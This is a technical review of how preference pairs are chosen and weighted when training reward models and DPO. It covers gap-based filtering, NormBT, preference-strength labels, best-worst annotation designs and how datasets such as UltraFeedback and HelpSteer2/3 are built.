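For both kinds of subset, the table shows the best result from several subset sizes, which biases the comparison with the full dataset in their favor. For Mistral, even a random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The widest pairs still beat the random subsets by 6 to 9 points. Performance fell when Lin and colleagues kept too few pairs, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

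Filtering probably helps mainly by removing bad labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. Its judgments matched the dataset's labels for 83% of the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but for fewer than half of the fifth with the narrowest. More careful labels for the narrow pairs might therefore have worked as well as discarding them.

The reward models trained on wide pairs were also no better at ordering held-out pairs. They gave the human's choice a higher average probability, which Lin and colleagues call higher calibrated accuracy. But a reward model that usually gets the order right can raise this number by widening all the gaps between its scores, without ordering any pair differently.

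### Far apart in wording or in quality

Discarding narrow pairs harms the reward model if they contain distinctions it needs to learn. According to *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026), reward models already learn too little from some of these pairs, because Bradley–Terry training gives more weight to pairs whose responses the model represents very differently.

Write h₁ and h₂ for the representations of the preferred and rejected responses, which are the lists of features that enter the reward model's last layer, and g for the predicted reward gap. For the weights in that layer, the size of the gradient, which determines how much one pair changes them, is

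(1 − σ(g)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The first factor is the prediction error, which gives surprising answers more influence, as in any Bradley–Terry fit. The second factor is the distance between the representations, which does not depend on whether the prediction is right. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit with the same two factors.

The distance between two responses' representations is distinct from the gap in their utility. A refusal and a detailed answer to a dangerous request have very different representations, but two programs that differ by one bug have similar ones, even though the bug may make one of them useless.

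The distance between the two responses has an even larger effect on the pair's own predicted gap. A training step of size η changes the weights by η(1 − σ(g))(h₁ − h₂), which changes the predicted gap by η(1 − σ(g))‖h₁ − h₂‖². If two pairs have equal prediction errors but the responses in one are a tenth as far apart, that pair's predicted gap changes a hundredth as much.

Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖h₁ − h₂‖, where μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches. The closer pair's gap then changes a tenth as much as the other pair's, instead of a hundredth. They tested NormBT with two small models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. The scores are from RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

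| Model and training data | Reasoning, Bradley–Terry | Reasoning, NormBT | All categories, Bradley–Terry | All categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

Reasoning scores rose by 5.3 points on average. A gain is expected here because reasoning pairs have the most similar representations of any category. When NormBT and ordinary training disagreed about a pair, NormBT's advantage was also largest for similar representations. Some of the improvement may come from more stable training in general, since capping the size of updates alone raised Gemma's reasoning score from 75.4% to 78.0%.

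NormBT gives more weight to close pairs and Lin and colleagues removed them, but the two results are compatible because the pairs are close in different ways. The pairs that Lin and colleagues removed had similar rewards, and many had doubtful labels. NormBT helped most with pairs that have similar text and a clear right answer. A developer who filters by predicted reward gap could lose these clear pairs along with the doubtful ones, because a reward model that misses a bug gives the buggy program and the correct one about the same score.

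### Adding the strength of each preference

A developer can also keep all the pairs and use strength labels to indicate which gaps are wide. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes three common ways to put the labels into the loss:

- Subtract a margin from the gap, giving −log σ(g − m), where m might be 3 for the strongest label and 0 for the weakest.
- Multiply the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that a "much better" answer counts as much as three "slightly better" ones.
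- Replace certainty with a probability, such as 95% for the strongest label and 65% for the weakest.

With the probabilities, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.9 for 95% and 0.6 for 65%. With the other two methods, a larger gap always reduces the loss. The developer has to choose the numbers in all three methods, and a poor choice may do more harm than ignoring the labels. When Xie and colleagues tried margins on Unified-Feedback, overall accuracy fell by about one point for both models. Multiplying the loss slightly helped one model and slightly hurt the other.

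*Beyond Binary Preferences* instead learns the boundaries between labels from the data. It assumes that an annotator chooses "slightly better" or "much better" according to which thresholds the gap plus noise falls between. The trained model predicted held-out labels to within one level about 85% of the time, though coming within one level is not very demanding on a short scale. Merging the levels is simpler, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information.

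Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid assigning numbers to the labels and use only their order. Suppose an annotator preferred one response in each of two pairs, and the first preference seems stronger. If the reward gaps are g₁ and g₂, the probability of this result is

exp(g₁)/(exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂)/(exp(g₂) + 1)

This is the Plackett–Luce model applied to whole comparisons instead of responses. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. Ranking the real comparisons above it pushes their gaps above zero, so the model also learns which response won. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The method can rank each annotator's comparisons separately, so it would not matter that Ana says "much better" more readily than Ben.

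Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four human judgments of each. They used one randomly chosen judgment per pair as the label, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and repeated this 30 times. The table gives average scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
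|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Agreement worked best. With 70% of the pairs, it scored 53.1%, slightly more than Bradley–Terry scored with all of them. But it needed 2.8 times as many judgments for the same score, because measuring agreement took four judgments per pair and the Bradley–Terry model used only one. It would save money only for a developer who already has several judgments per pair.

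The small gain from stated strength could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different strength label from the same annotator, so the method treated them as ordinary pairs.

Ranking comparisons by response time worked no better than ranking them at random, even after Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length. Response time did indicate the size of the gap in the tilted-bar experiment described earlier, but MultiPref's annotators also rated separate qualities and wrote justifications, and the recorded time includes that work. A builder who wants to use response times should record when the annotator makes the choice.

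### Good, slightly better and equally good

A reward model can separate good responses from obviously bad ones and still fail on subtler comparisons. Xie and colleagues trained a Gemma reward model on Unified-Feedback with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. It scored 95% on RewardBench's Chat category but 40% on Chat-Hard, which is worse than guessing. *RightDiff* (2026) describes Chat-Hard as adversarial instructions where the better response may be less flattering or may refuse. The same model trained on Skywork's curated pairs scored 81% on Chat and 73% on Chat-Hard, so the training data can make a large difference.

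According to *RightDiff*, RewardBench rarely tests whether a reward model detects small differences in content or is misled by style. RM-Bench tests both, using deliberately inserted errors and superficially polished responses. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) gives examples of reward models that fail to recognize high quality in literary writing, complex reasoning and technical material. These examples come from prompts selected because the models disagreed on them, so they don't show how often reward models fail.

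These tests mostly use responses that differ slightly in text but greatly in quality. They are less informative about pairs of good responses where one is only slightly better. Such pairs are hard to include in a benchmark because people disagree about which response is better.

Equally good responses are easier to test, and current reward models do badly on them. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular reward models on prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The models scored correct answers above incorrect ones in 93% to 99% of comparisons. But they gave two correct answers similar scores only 35% to 45% of the time, even when "similar" allowed a difference of about 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. One model scored two winners, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, at −1.3 and −19.3, and scored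 Jack Sock, who did not win, at −18.8.

A dataset made only of best-versus-worst pairs might make this worse. It contains no near-ties, so the reward model gets no direct training in giving equally good responses the same score.

Near-ties also cause problems if their labels consistently favour a style. Viswanathan and colleagues built a dataset in which 80% of the pairs contrasted a correct response with an incorrect one. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the label favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly". A language model trained on the resulting rewards hedged increasingly and eventually became worse at the task. Performance also declined, but by less, when only 10% of the pairs were about hedging.

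Their remedy is to group responses whose rewards are probably the same and give every response in a group the same reward. To estimate the reward model's uncertainty, they score each response four times with small random parts of the model switched off and measure how much the scores vary. In ten of 24 comparisons of language models trained with and without grouping, grouping improved the results by more than one standard deviation, and it never made them worse by that much. With only three runs per setting, however, the test could have missed some harm. In one setting, average accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run failed.

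Grouping can also erase real differences. For one of the four reward models, grouping raised the share of equally good pairs with similar scores from 41% to 79%, but the share of good-versus-bad pairs that the model clearly separated fell from 97% to 83%.

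## Language models trained directly on best-versus-worst pairs

Many developers use best-versus-worst pairs without training a new reward model on them. They use an existing reward model to pick the pairs, then train the language model on those pairs with DPO. The common recipe has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the language model.
2. Score the responses with the reward model.
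3. Keep the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
4. Train the language model on these pairs with DPO.

Software picks these assigned extreme pairs, and its scores play no further part once the pairs exist.

Developers often sample five responses per prompt, but the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes sampling four. A judge model scored most of the responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers then threw out pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to reduce the influence of length.

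### Pairing the same responses in 21 ways

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more responses does not improve training on best-versus-worst pairs, even though the best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of five. They trained four models on prompts from UltraFeedback and scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. A length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

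The table shows this win rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8% before training. The middle column assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| Responses per prompt | Average position of the lowest score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 standard deviations below the mean | 45.2% |
| 20 | 1.9 below | 46.9% |
| 60 | 2.3 below | 43.0% |
| 200 | 2.7 below | 43.1% |
| 400 | 3.0 below | 42.0% |

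To find out which pairs work best, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They kept seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models on each dataset, for a total of 84 trained models.

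Pairing the response two standard deviations above the mean with the one two below it usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual recipe with five responses. Pairing the response two standard deviations above the mean with the response one standard deviation above it gave only 34.63%. None of the 84 models did worse than before training.

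They repeated 11 of the pairings for this model with 400 responses per prompt:

| Rejected response | Chosen: the highest | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| The mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | – |

Replacing the lowest response with a response two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate by 7 points in one column and 11 in the other. Sampling error is unlikely to explain these gains, since the standard error of a win rate near 50% on 805 questions is about 1.8 points. Responses anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well when paired with the highest response.

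The 3-point advantage over the usual recipe is also less certain, because it is little more than one standard error of the difference between two such win rates. The SimPO paper, which introduced a variant of DPO, had already reported 48.2% for the same model trained with ordinary DPO on the best and worst of five responses.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the responses as the chosen response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. With this rule, results mostly improved as the number of responses grew from five to 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response scoring two standard deviations below the mean. If scores were normally distributed, it would average only 1.2 standard deviations below, but judging by the table, the difference hardly matters.

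### Why the very worst response is a poor contrast

Widening the score gap in a pair helps at first because it makes the label more reliable. The imperfect scorer from the West-of-N example orders 72.5% of random pairs correctly. When two responses are one standard deviation apart in score, the higher-scoring one is truly better 73% of the time, compared with 89% at two standard deviations and 99% at four. Widening the gap further can remove almost no more errors, so any drawback of a stranger rejected response will outweigh the benefit.

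Training on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They argue that log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is a response's score, flattens out when the scores are far apart, which leaves the model little to learn.

The explicit gap between two responses, which is the difference between their reward-model scores, is distinct from the implicit gap, which is the difference in β log(π/π₀). DPO uses β log(π/π₀) in place of a reward, and only the implicit gap appears in its loss. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the implicit gap is zero for every pair when training starts, because the language model π and its reference π₀ are still identical. A pair's weight in training is σ(−implicit gap), so every pair starts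 with a weight of 0.5, however far apart its reward-model scores are. The weight drops to 0.12 at an implicit gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4.

The flattening therefore begins only as the model learns to separate the two responses. The model probably learns this fastest when the rejected response is an obvious failure, which would explain the low training loss.

The model can also widen the implicit gap without getting better at writing good responses. With β = 0.1, making the rejected response e²⁰ times less likely adds 2 to the gap, even if the chosen response is no more likely than before. In a response of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), making each token about 6% less likely is enough. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a model with 4 billion parameters and found that at least 96% of the growth in the implicit gap came from making rejected responses less likely. The training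 included an extra term that held the chosen responses' probability steady, so this figure may be lower for ordinary DPO.

The lowest-scoring of several hundred responses may be bad for an unusual reason, such as endless repetition or an answer in the wrong language. Making such responses even rarer would do little to improve the model's ordinary answers. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not show that it is the cause.

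### Better chosen responses or wider gaps

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen response matters far more than the contrast. They measured explicit gaps with a Skywork reward model and sorted five responses to each prompt into tiers, from best to worst. The responses came from several sources, including stronger models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations and averaged three runs of each. These are the length-controlled win rates for UltraFeedback prompts:

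| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response shifted it by at most 2.9 points. Pairing the best response with the worst still worked better than any other combination on this benchmark.

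When the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is wide, the chosen response is usually better too, so Pan and colleagues also tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Their theory starts from the same formula as the earlier result about software that picks the extremes. If p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of independently drawn chosen and rejected responses, the DPO loss is lowest when

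π is proportional to π₀ × (p₊/p₋)^(1/β)

Suppose two datasets differ only in which bad responses are in the rejected set, and those responses are almost never chosen. The ratio is then close to zero for all of them, so the two datasets lead to similar models.

The formula describes the minimum of the loss, which real training never reaches. With the best and worst of five from separate batches and β = 0.01, the value Xiao and colleagues used for Llama, reaching the minimum would make a response at the 60th percentile about 10⁷⁰ times more likely relative to one at the median. What the model learns before training stops therefore matters more than the minimum.

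Pan and colleagues also consider a case in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are random samples from the model as it trains. When β is small, all pairs have a weight of about one half. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the average gradient of log π over the model's own samples is zero. The rejected responses therefore cancel out on average, leaving something close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 35.8%. The cancellation requires random samples, so it does not happen when software picks the worst one.

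The tables from the two studies agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Xiao and colleagues also found that the choice of rejected response matters little over a broad middle range, and the worst of five responses usually falls within that range. Their large losses came from using the lowest of hundreds of responses, which Pan and colleagues did not test, and from using rejected responses that were almost as good as the chosen ones. Training on the highest response paired with a response two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of only 28.4%, so a good chosen response is not enough if the rejected one is too similar in quality.

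### How wide is too wide?

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the explicit gap by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score each response from 0 to 9. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave the best average across several benchmarks, 1.3 points above pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 points above pairs with a gap of 4 or more. The quality of the chosen response again mattered more. When the gaps were similar, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

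Tsai and colleagues found almost no effect of width. They rebuilt an iterative form of DPO in which GPT-4o rated responses from 0 to 6, including one response that it had written itself. They then varied the smallest gap that a pair needed to enter the training data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Smallest gap allowed | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
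| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The chosen responses averaged at least 5.8 out of 6 in every row of the table, but the number of pairs changed 80-fold between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of the gap. He and colleagues matched their groups in size but apparently not in the quality of the chosen responses, so weaker ones may explain part of the 5.4-point penalty they found for wide gaps.

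The rejected responses in the last row were very poor, yet they did no visible harm. This need not contradict the losses Xiao and colleagues found, because a low rating is different from a low rank. A response rated 1 out of 6 may be a typical failure on a hard prompt, whereas the lowest of 400 responses is an outlier even on an easy one.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) also found that a moderate gap worked best, in this case between the two models that wrote the responses. DPO performed best when one model's response won 74% of the time, well below the 92% win rate that is most informative about the weight of a single feature.

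### What the language model already knows

A wide explicit gap suggests that the label is right, while a small implicit gap suggests that the language model has not yet learned the difference. The same pair can have both, and *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the two gaps. Implicit gaps from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed well with each other. Explicit gaps also depend on the scorer, since pairs with the widest possible gaps under one reward model could be ambiguous under another that was about as accurate.

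Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. They measured the gaps with a Llama 3 model that had gone through DPO, using its earlier version as the reference, and then trained a different model on the selected pairs. On four datasets, training on these pairs beat training on a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. It matched or beat training on all the pairs.

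Each of these gains is within the sampling error of about 1.4 points, though all four are in the same direction. The theory behind them is weaker, because Qi and colleagues argue that small gaps produce large gradients, but those gaps come from the model that selects the pairs. The model they train starts with an implicit gap of zero on every pair.

They also rank gaps by their signed value, so pairs on which the selecting model ranks the rejected response higher come first. If more than 10% of pairs are like this, the selected data will consist entirely of such pairs. Some will be hard cases and others labelling errors.

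Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, try to avoid those errors by combining both gaps. They score each pair by

|explicit gap| − |implicit gap|

and keep the pairs with the highest scores. ArmoRM supplies the explicit gap in their main tests. DPO's implicit gap would be zero before training, so they use SimPO's version, which is β times the difference in average log-probability per token.

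One of their examples shows why they subtract the absolute values of the gaps. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the language model's implicit gap was 5.5 in favour of the correct answer. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, which makes the mislabelled pair look extremely valuable. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

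Huang and colleagues selected 40% of the pairs in this way and trained two models with SimPO. The length-controlled win rate was 2.5 points higher for Llama-3-8B and 6.2 points higher for Gemma-2-9B than with a random 40%. Selecting only for a wide explicit gap or only for a small implicit gap also helped, but less. The benefit may depend on the training method. In a later test with newly generated prompts, adding 10,000 selected pairs to Llama's training data gave a win rate of 42.8% with DPO, compared with 42.7% for 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. With SimPO, the figures were 43.8% and 35.8%.

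In *GapPO*, Chang, Sun and colleagues use only the explicit gap and give pairs with wider gaps more weight in training. They report better results than with four other training methods, but mainly on how well the language model's implicit rewards order pairs of responses, which can improve without the model writing better answers.

### Differences that should not matter

Two responses can be far apart in quality and also differ in length, tone and layout. DPO has no way to tell which of these differences earned the higher score. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore look for pairs with a large explicit gap and few other differences. They score each pair by

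(σ(g) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

where g is the gap in ArmoRM scores, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the language model before training.

Across their trained models, the average value of this measure correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the explicit gap alone. They then used the measure to choose pairs from five responses per prompt, instead of taking the top and bottom responses. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this reduced the average explicit gap by 15% and the other differences by 24%, and the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the win rate barely changed, probably because its responses were already so similar that the top and bottom ones made good pairs.

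Ignoring the explicit gap and choosing the most similar responses gave the Llama 2 model a much lower win rate, 14.8% against 22.4%. Differences in style hurt performance most when Huang and Goyal always chose the response from a stronger model and rejected the one from a weaker model. With these pairs, the smaller Llama model's win rate fell from 14.2% before training to 10.3%. The stronger model used more emojis, for example, and the trained models picked up such habits.

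In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about close pairs. They trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code and solve mathematical problems. For each model, they changed only the source of the rejected responses. Automatic checks confirmed that every chosen response was right and every rejected one was wrong, so label noise cannot explain the results.

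Wrong answers from smaller models worked better as rejected responses than the trained model's own did, at every size. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when rejected responses from a 1-billion-parameter model replaced its own. Among wrong answers from the same source, those to which the trained model assigned lower probability also worked better.

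Cai and colleagues explain this with a task that asks for the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, and fails only when all the numbers are negative. The second program shares most of its logic with the correct one, so training against it gives the model less useful contrast than training against the first. The rejected response still has to resemble an attempt at the task, because replacing it with gibberish of the same length added little beyond further training on the chosen responses.

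This conflicts with Huang and Goyal's measure, which would favour the near miss. The kind of task may explain the disagreement. In conversation, many differences between two responses are matters of style, and removing them makes it clearer what the model should learn. Two programs for the same task have fewer such differences, so making them more alike can also remove the useful contrast. Nobody seems to have tested both methods on the same data.

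### How far the evidence reaches

No one seems to have directly replicated the 21 pairings. The closest newer tests are by Tsai and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, and both changed other parts of the training recipe. Tsai and colleagues published in November 2026 but ran their experiments in 2024, with one run per setting.

Except for those that Cai and colleagues trained, the models in these experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Larger models may make different mistakes, and their worst responses may be less obviously bad. The studies are also not fully independent, because most used prompts from UltraFeedback and several used ArmoRM to measure the explicit gap.

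Language models also judged most of the results. In Tsai and colleagues' work, GPT-4o wrote some of the training responses, rated all of them and judged the final answers, so the trained model may have improved partly by becoming more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a finding that one specially crafted response, repeated for every question, can reach a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. A gain of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark is weak evidence that people would prefer the trained model.

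Training settings can also change which gap looks best. *ξ-DPO* (2026) adds a target for how far apart training should push the two responses, and the best target differed between datasets with narrow and wide explicit gaps. Setting the target too high for the narrow-gap data made the model repeat itself.

None of these experiments trained a model on best-worst answers from people. The worst of four responses would average only about one standard deviation below the mean, and Xiao and colleagues found that the choice of rejected response mattered little in that range. Their warning about the very worst response therefore applies much less to an annotator who reads four responses than to software that searches through dozens or hundreds.

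## Building a preference dataset

One person can read four responses and pick the best and the worst, so a builder can use best-worst questions with human annotators. Whether to use them depends on what the data is for.

| Purpose | What to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out bad responses | Best and worst of a set, then whether each is acceptable | The worst pick finds the weakest response but does not show whether it is bad |
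| Rank good responses | Close pairs, or sets made up only of good responses | A bad response would take the worst pick and leave the good ones in the middle |
| Learn the size of preferences | Pairs with moderate gaps, each judged many times | The size of a gap shows in how often people pick the worse response |
| Map disagreement | Sets of three or more, with several answers linked to each person | Anonymous pairs can make two opposed groups look indifferent |

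### Seven responses in seven sets

Suppose a builder wants to rank seven responses to one prompt. Few annotators could keep seven long responses in mind, so the builder shows them four at a time. Louviere and colleagues recommend choosing each set of four with a balanced incomplete block design, like the one in the weekend-destination survey. They warn that if one option keeps coming back, people may conclude that the survey is really about that option.

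Seven responses can be arranged in seven sets of four so that each response appears in four sets and each pair appears together in two. The responses here are numbered from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), an order that neither the builder nor the annotators know. The table shows the answers of an annotator who makes no mistakes.

| Set | Order on screen | Best | Worst | Pair left without an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
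| 1 | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 and 6 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 7, 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 and 5 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 4, 7, 2, 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 5, 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 6, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 and 5 |
| 7 | 7, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 and 6 |

Each row is the one above with 1 added to every number and 8 replaced by 1. Each response then appears once in each of the four screen positions, so a habit of favouring the top of the list helps all responses equally. Statisticians call this a Youden design.

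Each answer orders five pairs, giving 35 orders in total. Fifteen pairs get two orders, five get one, and the pair 3–4 gets none because neither response is best or worst whenever they appear together. A different assignment of responses to numbers would leave different pairs without an order. Averaged over all assignments, an error-free annotator leaves 0.9 of the 21 pairs without an order, and these pairs are always among the responses ranked third, fourth and fifth.

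The alternative is to ask about all 21 pairs separately:

| | Seven best-worst questions | 21 pair questions |
|---|---|---|
| Orders obtained | 35 | 21 |
| Different pairs put in order | 20 | 21 |
| Responses to read | 28 | 42 |
| Reading time at 75 seconds each | 35 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Standard error of a gap, if all seven are nearly tied | 0.93 | 1.07 |

The last row assumes the maxdiff model for sets and Bradley–Terry for pairs. The variance of an estimated gap is 6/7 for the best-worst questions and 8/7 for the pairs, so the best-worst questions give a third more information with a third less reading, or twice as much information per response read. As with a single set, the extra noise from reading four responses at once could cancel this advantage.

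Neither method reliably ranks the close responses after one round. If neighbouring responses are 0.5 apart, the standard error is about twice that gap. One of the 21 questions compares responses 3 and 4, but a single answer to it would be right only 62% of the time.

Counting best and worst picks can also create an order that nobody expressed. In the first table, response 3 scores +1 and response 4 scores 0, but all seven answers would be the same if response 4 were better. Response 3 gets its point from set 7, where the other responses are all weak. A maxdiff fit with a light penalty gives the two about the same score.

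If the responses are short, it may be simpler and better to have one person read all seven once and rank them. The reading would take under nine minutes even at 300 words each.

### Asking again about close pairs

If three annotators answer each of the seven questions in the first round, the standard error of a gap falls to about 0.5. The builder can then ask other annotators directly about the pairs whose estimated gap is less than about 1.

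For the majority to favour the better response 95% of the time, the builder needs 11 answers if the gap is 1 and about 40 if it is 0.5. Collecting 11 answers about one pair means reading 22 responses, nearly as many as in a full round of the seven sets. The builder should therefore follow up only the pairs that matter. To find the best response, for example, the builder need only ask about the top two or three.

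Setting a limit on the number of answers in advance also helps. With 11 answers and a gap of 0.5, the majority is right about 80% of the time. If the vote is still nearly even at the limit, the builder can label the responses "about equal". A developer can use these pairs to check whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good responses.

The builder should fit one model to both rounds but give the pair questions their own scale factor. Treating a pair as a best-worst set of two would halve the estimated gap between its two responses, and annotators may also be more careful with two responses than with four.

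Commercial annotation suits this schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, with data arriving weekly, so the early batches could contain the sets and the later ones the close pairs.

### What to record

For each question, the builder should store:

- **The whole set**, including the responses nobody picked, the model that wrote each one and the rule that brought them together. An exact fit needs the middle responses, and the rule distinguishes a best-worst answer from an assigned extreme pair.
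- **The display order**, to check whether people favour a position.
- **Both picks**, stored separately, with the order in which the annotator made them. The builder can then test whether people judge best and worst by the same standard.
- **An acceptability judgment**, which anchors the scores.
- **A pseudonymous annotator code**, meaning a code that links one person's answers without revealing who the person is. Without it, the builder cannot separate lasting disagreement from noise.
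- **Repeated questions**, marked as repeats. A few from each annotator show how often people contradict themselves.

Many training files keep only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. If the builder reduced the seven answers above to this format, the file would contain 1 over 7 twice, and 1 over 6, 1 over 5, 2 over 7, 2 over 6 and 3 over 7 once each. It would lose 28 of the 35 orders. Response 4 would not appear, and no pair would compare two of the top three responses or two of the bottom three. A builder can always produce such a file from the full record, but the conversion can't be reversed.

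### How existing datasets do it

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known, rich dataset that developers usually reduce to pairs. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated the four responses together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 340,025 comparison pairs.

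Developers often train on a much smaller version, first made for a chatbot called Zephyr. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that Zephyr's developers used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. This version has 61,100 training pairs, about 18% of the original number, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). The rejected response is the second best one time in three, so the pairs are not consistently best-versus-worst, and the file does not show which pairs are close.

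Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses at once so that it would apply the same standard to each. A later study by He and colleagues found that an AI judge can do better when it scores one response at a time. Models trained on those separate scores averaged 43.5 across five benchmarks, compared with 41.5 when the judge scored two responses together. A builder who uses an AI judge should probably test both separate and joint scoring.

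The HelpSteer datasets use human annotators and keep more of each judgment, including the strength labels. To get one label per pair for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA coded the annotators' answers from −3 to +3, averaged the three closest and rounded the result. It dropped 10% of the tasks because even those three answers differed too much, and excluded another 22% of samples because the average rounded to zero. This filtering makes the training labels more reliable but removes many of the close pairs.

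Those annotators also rated each response separately. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them, so a direct comparison can reveal differences that a five-point scale misses.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* has 40,476 samples. Its public release includes the zero-preference pairs, although NVIDIA did not train its reward models on them. It leaves out every sample that any annotator marked as having no valid response, which is what a builder would want for filtering out bad responses. The dataset also shows why it is useful to record who judged each sample. One company's annotators mostly answered "better", while another's clustered around "slightly better". The two groups judged different kinds of prompts, so the difference could come from how the annotators used the scale or from the responses themselves.

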